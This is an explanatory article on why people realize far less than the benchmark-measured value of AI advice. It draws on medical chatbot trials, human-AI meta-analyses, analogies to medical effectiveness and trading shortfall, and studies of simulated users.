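# Why users rarely realize the benchmarked value of AI advice

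## What do the benchmarked value and the realized value of AI advice mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice on subjects such as symptoms, program code and customer complaints. Developers usually describe the quality of that advice with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score the system, in most cases without a human user. University of Oxford researchers ran a trial of chatbots released in 2024 with about 1,300 members of the British public. The chatbots named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of the test cases when they worked alone. People who consulted the same chatbots about the same cases named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on their usual sources.

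The benchmarked value of an AI system, also called its nominal value, is the benefit people would get if they always received and acted on advice as good as the system's test score. The realized value is the improvement in results that people actually get from having the system. Both are measured against a baseline, which is how well the same people do without the AI, using whatever they would otherwise use. The benefit implied by a test score of 95% is therefore the difference between that score and the baseline. For a medical question, people might otherwise use a search engine, a pharmacist or a cousin who is a nurse, and the same AI is worth more to a person who has none of them.

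### Three comparisons

Studies of AI advice make three comparisons that sound alike, and readers often take the result of one for the result of another.

- AI alone against people alone. Both answer the same questions separately. The result matters to someone who has to hand a task to either the AI or a person, and the benchmarked value rests on it.
- People with AI against people alone. The result matters to someone deciding whether to give people the AI at all. The realized value is a difference of this kind.
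- People with AI against AI alone. The result matters to someone deciding whether a person should stand between the advice and the action, since it shows whether the person's judgment improves on the advice or spoils it.

An AI that beats people on a test won't necessarily help them, because the test compares it with people working without its advice. An AI may also help people a great deal even if they do worse with it than it does alone, though people often overlook this.

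*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which argues for judging generative AI by its usefulness in practice, uses the term "temporal collapse" for a related confusion, in which evaluators mistake short-term or AI-assisted performance for a lasting ability. A student who writes better essays with a chatbot has gained something, but comparing people who use AI with people who work alone does not show whether the student will write better without it next year.

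### The chain between a score and a benefit

For an AI that scores well on a benchmark to help someone, that person must have access to it, ask in time for the answer to matter, and describe the problem, including the facts the AI needs. The AI must then give good advice based on that description, and the person must accept the advice and carry it out.

Most of these links have a name. Uptake is the share of occasions when people who could use the AI do use it. Latency is the delay between when a person needs advice and when they get it. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and over-reliance is following wrong advice. Execution is carrying out the advised action after deciding on it.

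A benchmark tests almost none of this. Whoever wrote the question knew which facts mattered and included them, and nobody has to believe the answer or act on it. Even the quality of the advice may differ between the test and ordinary use. Testers commonly send their questions through an API (a programming interface), while most of the public types into a chat window, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores from the first do not reliably carry over to the second.

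Losses along the chain multiply. If each of five links holds on 90% of the occasions that reach it, all five hold on about 59% of occasions (0.9⁵), and a sixth link of the same quality lowers this to 53%. The links don't have to be independent, but each percentage must count only the occasions that reached that link. The result can therefore be badly wrong if someone combines an uptake figure from one hospital with an acceptance figure from another.

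If people fall back exactly to their baseline when the chain breaks, they keep 59% of the benchmarked gain. But if they follow a wrong answer on a problem they would have solved unaided, they do worse than their baseline, and enough such cases can eliminate the gain.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and come from no study. An AI is right 95% of the time when it works alone, and people alone are right 60% of the time, so the benchmarked gain is 35 points. In practice:

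- The AI is available in time, and people use it, on 80% of occasions.
- Given what users tell it, the AI is right 80% of the time.
- Users accept 85% of its right answers and follow half of its wrong ones.
- Whenever they do not follow it, they are right 30% of the time.
- People carry out 90% of their choices, with or without the AI.

The 30% is lower than the 60% that people manage unaided because these cases are harder than average. These are cases where people either rejected a right answer from the AI, often because they already favored a wrong one, or had a problem that the AI got wrong.

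Suppose people use the AI 1,000 times, and it gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. They accept 680 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. In the other 220 cases, they reject the AI's answer and use their own, which is right 66 times. In total, they are right 746 times, or 74.6% of the time.

On the remaining fifth of occasions, people don't use the AI and are right 60% of the time, as before. Averaged over all occasions, they are right 71.7% of the time. They carry out nine in ten of their choices, so they take the right action on 64.5% of occasions, compared with 54% without the AI. The realized gain is about 10.5 percentage points, or 30% of the benchmarked gain.

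The same calculation in symbols:

```
P = q·a + r·[ q·(1 − a) + (1 − q)·(1 − f) ]
realized gain = e · u · (P − b)
```

Here *q* is how often the AI is right given what users tell it, *a* is the share of its right answers they follow, *f* is the share of its wrong answers they follow, and *r* is how often they are right when they do not follow it. *P* is how often users are right when they use the AI, *b* is the baseline, *u* is the share of occasions on which people get and use the AI in time, and *e* is the share of choices they carry out. The benchmark score affects the realized gain only through *q*, so a developer who raised the score from 95% to 99% without changing *q* would raise the benchmarked gain to 39 points but leave the realized gain at 10.5.

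A newspaper could truthfully report any of three differences. The AI alone scores 35 points higher than people alone. When people use the AI, they score 14.6 points higher than people alone and 20.4 points lower than the AI alone.

The example also shows where an improvement would pay. Each row below repairs one link and leaves the others as they were.

| Repair | Right on occasions of use | Realized gain (points) |
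|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 10.5 |
| Everyone uses the AI, in time | 74.6% | 13.1 |
| The AI is right 95% of the time on users' own accounts | 85.8% | 18.6 |
| Users accept every right answer and no wrong one | 86.0% | 18.7 |
| People carry out every choice | 74.6% | 11.7 |

With these numbers, better descriptions and better judgment of the answers add far more value than wider use or better follow-through. But the numbers are invented, and a different set would give a different ranking. The table therefore doesn't show which link is weakest in any real setting, and finding that out requires measuring the links.

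If all four repairs happen together, the realized value is 36.5 points, slightly more than the benchmarked 35, because users who catch every wrong answer and solve some of those problems themselves do better than the AI alone. The realized value can also be negative. If users' accounts were so poor that the AI was right only half the time, people using it would be right 52% of the time, 8 points less than if they had never asked. In this example, asking the AI helps only if it is right more than about 60% of the time on what users tell it.

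### Efficacy and effectiveness in medicine

Medical researchers drew the same distinction for treatments long before chatbots existed. Haynes, in *Can it work?*, credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with the main concepts. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of healthcare practice. A third concept, efficiency, relates the effect to the resources it takes. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* notes that Cochrane himself called the first two "effectiveness" and "efficiency", and that the health researcher Brian Flay defined them under their present names in 1986.

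Much of the difference depends on whom researchers count. According to *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research*, efficacy concerns people who receive a treatment, while effectiveness concerns people who are offered it, some of whom will not take it. The paper treats the two as ends of a continuum, and most trials mix them. The statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch had drawn a similar distinction in 1967 between "explanatory" and "pragmatic" trials. According to *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, a history of the idea, they opened their paper by complaining that most trials of treatments were badly formulated because their designers had not decided which of two problems they meant to solve.

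A treatment must be efficacious to be effective, but efficacy does not guarantee effectiveness. So if a trial under everyday conditions finds no benefit, and no one has first run a trial under ideal conditions, researchers cannot tell whether the treatment is useless or never properly reached the patients. Similarly, a clinic that sees no improvement after buying an AI system has learned little about the advice itself unless it also knows how often staff saw the advice and followed it.

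A benchmark tests AI advice less directly than an efficacy trial tests a treatment. An efficacy trial gives the treatment to real people and compares them with a control group, while most benchmarks involve neither real users nor a control group. A closer counterpart of an efficacy trial would be a study that gives trained people the AI, along with time, support and complete information, and compares them with similar people who don't have the AI.

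*When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the difference between efficacy and effectiveness the "implementation gap" and describes it as health benefit lost between controlled research and routine care. Benefit is usually lost, but *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* points out that a treatment may be more effective in practice than its efficacy suggested, depending on how practical obstacles and choices made for individual patients interact. AI advice could also be more useful in practice than in tests. If people turn to it mainly for the problems they find hardest, they may gain more on those problems than the average gain across all the problems in a test.

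Medicine has its own version of the chain. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between research findings and patients. The clinician has to know about the evidence, accept it, apply it to the right patients, feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to prescribe it. The patient then has to agree to the treatment and keep taking it. Scott and Glasziou report that clinicians and patients routinely follow no more than a third of guideline recommendations on average, and that patients' adherence to appropriate care averages no more than 50%. If each of the seven steps succeeded 85% of the time, all seven would succeed only 32% of the time, so moderate losses at each step are enough to produce a figure near one third. The one-third figure is based on clinicians' and patients' own reports, so it is probably too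 high.

### Implementation shortfall in finance

Investors can measure this kind of gap more exactly, because both sides are in dollars. A paper portfolio is an imaginary one that buys each share at its price when the investor decided to buy it. In 1988 the finance scholar André Perold named the difference between its return and the real portfolio's return the implementation shortfall. Leinweber (2002) says in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* that Jack Treynor had suggested the measure in 1981. He gives the example of Value Line, a newsletter that recommended stocks and also ran a fund that made the recommended trades shortly after publication. From 1979 to 1991 the paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the real fund 16.1%. Over twelve years at those rates, a dollar grows to about $16 on paper and $6 in the fund. Leinweber attributes the difference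 to the cost of implementation, although funds also charge fees, which are not usually counted as trading costs.

The shortfall consists of losses from delay, trading costs and trades never made. Suppose an investor decides to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, but the price is $10.10 by the time the order reaches the market. The investor's own buying pushes the price up, so the first 800 shares cost $10.15 on average. The other 200 are never bought. The price then rises to $11.00. The paper profit is $1,000, but the real profit is $680. Of the missing $320, delay accounts for $80 (800 shares at 10 cents), trading costs for $40 (800 shares at 5 cents) and the trades never made for $200 (200 shares at $1.00).

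This three-way split is a little younger than the concept. According to *Effective Trade Execution* (2012), Perold's formula had two terms, the cost of executed trades and the opportunity lost on unexecuted ones, and Wagner and Glass made delay a separate term in 2001. The CFA Institute's curriculum reading *Trading Costs and Electronic Markets* (2026) lists market impact, delay and opportunity costs. The gap is still large for some strategies. In *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025) compared textbook stock-picking strategies with versions that investors could buy through funds and found a difference of 2% to 4% a year. Trading costs and the fees for borrowing shares explained 58% of it, and they interpret the rest as the cost of not holding the exact paper portfolio.

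Delay in trading corresponds closely to latency in AI advice, as do trades never made to advice that users don't take up or fail to carry out. Trading cost carries over less well, because a patient who asks a chatbot a question doesn't make the answer worse for everyone else. The nearest equivalent is the drop in quality between the AI's answer to a complete test question and its answer to a user's partial account.

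The realized value of AI advice should be measured across everyone who was offered it, including people who didn't consult the AI, understand it or follow its advice. An example from finance shows the error in leaving them out. In *Transaction costs*, Hasbrouck (2015) imagines a hedge fund that tries 100 orders to buy at the going price and 100 "limit orders", which go through only if a seller accepts a lower price. All of the ordinary orders go through, at 5 cents a share above the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes. Some of the limit orders go through, at 5 cents below it. The fund wrongly concludes that limit orders are better, because it ignores the ones that failed. Those were for shares whose price had risen, which were the shares the fund most wanted. Medical researchers typically guard against the same error by counting everyone to whom doctors offered a treatment.

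Leinweber adds that the true cost of a trade is the difference between its price and the price that would have prevailed if the investor had stayed out, which nobody can observe. Similarly, nobody can observe what a particular patient would have done without the chatbot. An investor can at least write down the price at the moment of decision and measure from there. With advice, the best available substitute is a comparison group of similar people who do not have the AI, ideally with access to the AI assigned at random.

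## How large is the gap, and do better models shrink it?

The share of the benchmarked value that people realize varies widely by task, so a single trial, such as the Oxford one on medical chatbots, can't show how large the gap usually is. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a better estimate.

### Averages over many tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and people working with that AI. Because the experiments scored performance on different scales, the paper reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person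 with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was stronger. The second comparison is a strict test, because nobody facing a new task knows for certain which of the two will do better.

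The combination of person and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons covered creation tasks, and the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination trailed the AI by 0.54, although it beat people alone by 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%, so people gained 14 of the 18 points by which the AI outscored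 them. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Someone who saw only the bird scores for people alone and the AI alone would have concluded that the AI couldn't help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, but they did not test this.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative, meaning that they did not produce text, images or code. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an analysis restricted to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents re-run the analysis as new papers appear. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set, and the pattern is the same. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the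 AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had also tested the AI alone.

It would be a mistake to read the change from 0.23 to 0.35 as a widening gap. The margins of error overlap, and when Vaccaro and colleagues removed the outlying experiments, the 0.35 fell to 0.20. The figures do give some reason to doubt that generative AI closed the gap. There are also reasons for caution about the 2026 numbers themselves:

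- AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.
- Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.
- The analysis admits only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes long enough that the newest models are probably scarce in it.

As in 2024, people gained more over their own baseline when the AI alone outperformed them. A stronger model may therefore increase the value people get from AI advice even as they fall further behind what the model can do alone.

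### Doctors who use language models

The pooled estimate for medicine is lower. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of physicians who made diagnoses with and without a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 498 physicians did 0.20 standard deviations better with the model. An update that extends the search to June 2026 and includes 42 studies with 101 comparisons puts the gain at 0.22, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.27, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). By a standard conversion, that gain would raise a physician's share of correct diagnoses from 60% to about 69%.

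Individual trials vary widely around this average. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a rise in correct diagnoses from 65% to 75%. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one.

The estimate barely moved while the number of studies nearly tripled. If the update kept the original 43 comparisons and weighted all comparisons equally, the 58 new ones would average about 0.23. This is weak evidence that newer models alone have not transformed what doctors get out of AI. The evidence is weak because an average over old and new models can hide a trend, and because results also depend on the medical field and on which model the physicians used. Yesil Science notes that most of the trials were simulations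 or preprints, so they are closer to the efficacy trials in the previous section than to a working clinic.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, similarly found that AI improved clinicians' performance and that juniors gained more than seniors. But clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone.

### Ordinary workplaces

The gains researchers detect outside trials are smaller still. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots estimated that they saved 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings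 or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They estimate that 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay.

Trials of AI on selected tasks often report much larger gains. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites company experiments in programming that found gains of 15% to 30%, and a few studies in which AI slowed people down. Much of the difference could arise because these trials measure only part of a person's work. If an AI cuts the time for some tasks by 15%, and those tasks fill a fifth of the week, it saves 3% of the week, but a trial of only those tasks will correctly report 15%.

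The Danish result has two limitations. Workers estimated their own time savings, which people don't always do accurately. Pay is also a poor measure of value, since an employer may keep the benefit or a worker may use the saved time for better work that isn't reflected in their pay. The result shows that large gains on particular tasks had not become large gains in pay by the end of 2024, with the chatbots of the time, but it doesn't show that those chatbots were useless.

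### The part of the gap that opens before anyone uses the AI

Some of the gap exists because benchmark tasks are easier than real work, or at least different from it, so benchmark scores overstate the value of the advice. A benchmark question usually comes with the relevant facts and an answer that a program can check, while a colleague who asks for a report on data centers supplies neither.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None of the models met that standard on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results,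 but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

No user was involved in the graded work, so poor prompting or misplaced trust can't explain those 17 points. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model has little opportunity to make these mistakes on a test with fixed answers. Results based on one organization's tasks and taste can't establish how large the difference would be elsewhere, and an accounting firm might rank the two models in the opposite order. But a buyer relying on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to Epoch, when in fact one was more useful.

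Luo and colleagues argue that programming tests almost always give the solver a perfectly defined problem. They wrote 45 problem templates with the vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business-specific rules found in real projects. They kept a template only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the tasks built from it and several leading models each solved at most 10%. Five models working alone then passed 0.67% of the tasks. Forty-five experienced developers passed 18.89% without AI and 31.11% with it.

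The models scored near zero because of how Luo and colleagues selected the tasks, so the score doesn't measure how well models program in general. Developers still gained 12 points from an AI that could do almost none of these tasks by itself. A person who works out what a vague request means can leave much of the code-writing to the AI. Such a set of tasks becomes outdated quickly, though, and current models may solve problems that no model could when the test was built.

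### How much of a better score reaches users

A few researchers have given different people different models for the same task to measure how much a higher benchmark score benefits users.

The largest of these studies, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone, then others with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. When people worked with the models, the 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points, less than a fifth of its original size.

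Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They gained more than the 15.5 points expected from comparing GPT-4o's score with their own unaided score. Llama's users gained even though Llama alone did worse than they did without it.

Copying the AI's answers can't fully explain the improvement, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. GPT-4o led people to abandon a right answer on about 9% of questions, but they moved from wrong to right on 29%. With Llama, the figures were about 12% and 25%.

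Being able to reply to the AI seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. These people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and did worse on every question it got wrong. They realized 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves.

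The 667 people also had an advantage over the public in the Oxford trial, because each exam question contained all the facts needed to answer it, so nobody had to decide which symptoms to mention.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that search a document and pass the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. They gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had the manual and an assistant running on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). At every size, people with the assistant did better than the assistant alone. People did worse with the smallest model than with the other two, but the difference between their results with the 8-billion and 70-billion models was not statistically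 significant.

This comparison favors the people, who could rephrase a question, split it up or open the manual, while the assistant working alone got each question once, in its original wording. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference between the two larger models. Froma and colleagues had no group that worked with the manual alone, so their study can't measure the realized value of any of the assistants.

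The most discouraging numbers come from a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), which asked people in Berkeley, California, to estimate the probabilities of real events, such as economic and political outcomes, that traders were betting on in the prediction market Polymarket. Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, four AI models alone averaged 5.5, and the market's prices scored 3.5.

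Ming sorted the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The nine who argued back and forth with the model scored 3.8, better than any of the four models alone. The average score for all 42 was about 13.6, so the group realized about one of the nine points of improvement available.

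These results are fragile. Ming assigned the styles after watching how people worked, and two of the groups have nine members each. She had to drop one participant whose score was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The data also don't fully support the title. Her main evidence is that people's own reasoning scores did not predict how well they forecast with AI, which is weak evidence about whether a better model would have helped them.

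The table compares the AI's lead over people working alone with the gain people made by using it. A negative lead means the AI did worse than people working alone.

| Study and task | AI's lead over people alone (points) | People's gain with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), fake hotel reviews | 18 | 14 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), bird pictures | −8 | 9 |
| Riedl and Weidmann, exam questions with GPT-4o | 15.5 | 24 |
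| Riedl and Weidmann, exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B | −16.5 | 16 |
| Luo and colleagues, programming | −18.2 | 12.2 |
| Ming, forecasting (reduction in error) | 9.2 | about 1 |

In four of the six rows, people gained more from using the AI than its lead over them, so they outperformed the AI alone. These are selected cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the opposite on average, but they show that adding a person doesn't always make a good AI's results worse.

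### Current models

The models in these comparisons are old. GPT-4o and all the Llama models date from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in Ming's pilot, dates from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro alone did no better on her questions than GPT-4o alone, so her study had little chance of detecting a benefit from newer models.

A somewhat more recent study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the autumn of 2025. Forty-two orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing the model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among the senior ones. These gains are large compared with the pooled figure for doctors. But the study had no group that reviewed the cases again without the model, so some of the improvement may have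 come from thinking about each case twice. Doctors also have unusually much to learn from a model about rare diseases.

The same experiments would probably come out differently today. When a model gets nearly every exam question right, its users have almost no room to beat it and can only match its answers or make them worse. On such questions, results like those of Riedl and Weidmann should become rarer as models improve, even as users gain more over what they could do alone. Users have more room to improve on the model's work in open-ended tasks, where Epoch still scored Fable 5.2 an average of 18 points below full marks, and where a person who can tell a key finding from a trivial one can contribute.

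## Why do people get worse answers from a chatbot than it gives when tested alone?

Unlike Riedl and Weidmann's participants, who worked on exam questions, someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to work out which facts matter, type them in and decide which part of the reply to believe. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots by Bean, Payne and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how answers get worse when people use them, because the researchers kept the conversations. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) compares the chatbots' answers when tested alone, their replies to users and the users' conclusions.

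### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario, and their combined list became the answer key for the conditions. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as diet or occupation, so that participants had to work out which ones mattered.

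The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Participants imagined the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers. An answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

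| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

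On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and mentioned one in about 69% of conversations. The larger drop came between the conversations and the users' final answers, which contained a relevant condition at most about half as often as the conversations did. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions.

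The control group did better than the people with chatbots. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if 34.5% of chatbot users succeeded, about 48% of the control group did. By that estimate, the benchmarked gain was about 47 percentage points and the realized gain was about minus 13. The control group was also more likely to name "red flag" conditions, the serious ones a doctor would want to rule out.

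The level of care matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. Participants chose the right level about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. The chatbots alone were right 56.3% of the time, so the benchmarked gain was only about 13 points, and participants got essentially none of it.

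The fall from 95% to 34% probably overstates the loss somewhat. The scoring rule favors long lists because one match is enough. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a chatbot answering alone may well name more. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse than that group. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic.

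### What went wrong in the conversations

To find the causes, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of these 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant whose scenario described gallstones left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which point to gallstones. The participants had just read a written account of the symptoms. Real patients have no such account, though they know more about their pain.

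Some people asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot answering that question may discuss stress and never get to the real cause.

The chatbots' advice also changed with small changes in wording. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of a bleed, so the case is partly another example of a missing fact. GPT-4o still failed badly, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

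When a chatbot did mention the right condition, it usually mentioned wrong ones too. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so someone picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have done almost as well. This isn't surprising, since people who could tell a likely diagnosis from an unlikely one would have had less need to ask. Two participants seem to have relied on how the chatbot sounded instead, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

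Some errors came from the chatbots alone. In two conversations, a chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the person supplied more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. A few people noticed such mistakes and got the chatbot to return to a correct answer.

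Thirty transcripts are too few to measure how much each problem worsens the answers. The true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her view, mostly because the chatbots communicated poorly rather than because they lacked medical knowledge. Given a complete account of a case, they nearly always named a relevant condition, although they still picked the wrong level of care almost half the time. They did much worse at interviewing a patient and at making the most important point stand out.

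### Can cheaper tests predict these failures?

A trial with more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the same problems.

They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each chatbot's score on the questions for a scenario with its users' score on that scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. More importantly, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' scores. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

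In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it to use plain language and short messages, and had it consult each of the three chatbots, in 300 conversations overall. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which reproduced only part of the drop from 95%, and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. They also varied less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right care in all ten attempts or in none.

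The simulation didn't even predict which scenarios people found difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing care, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Two studies of customer service suggest that this problem extends beyond medicine. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests and another model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, which were too cooperative, too alike in style, and lacking in realistic frustration and ambiguity. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and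 found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a developer can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately.

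*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much closer match. The researchers built simulated homes and workplaces in which an AI assistant sees what a person sees, as if through smart glasses, and tells the person how to do tasks such as cleaning up broken glass or finding a tool they put away earlier. A second model normally plays the person. As a check, three human participants took over that role on 36 of the 120 tasks, with each of four assistants.

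With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, three humans completed 15, 16 and 15 of the 36 tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the role of the person, completed 13. On average, Gemini and a human had the same result, success or failure, on 84.3% of tasks, compared with 85.2% for two humans. At these success rates, unrelated results would agree about half the time, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, though the comparison includes only three people.

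The tasks explain much of the difference from the Oxford study. In *InteractiveWorld*, the assistant sees what the person sees, so nobody has to decide which facts to mention. The person receives instructions to carry out and seldom has to choose among several suggestions, and the researchers told the simulated people to follow the assistant's guidance. This design mostly removes the two steps at which the Oxford participants lost the right answer.

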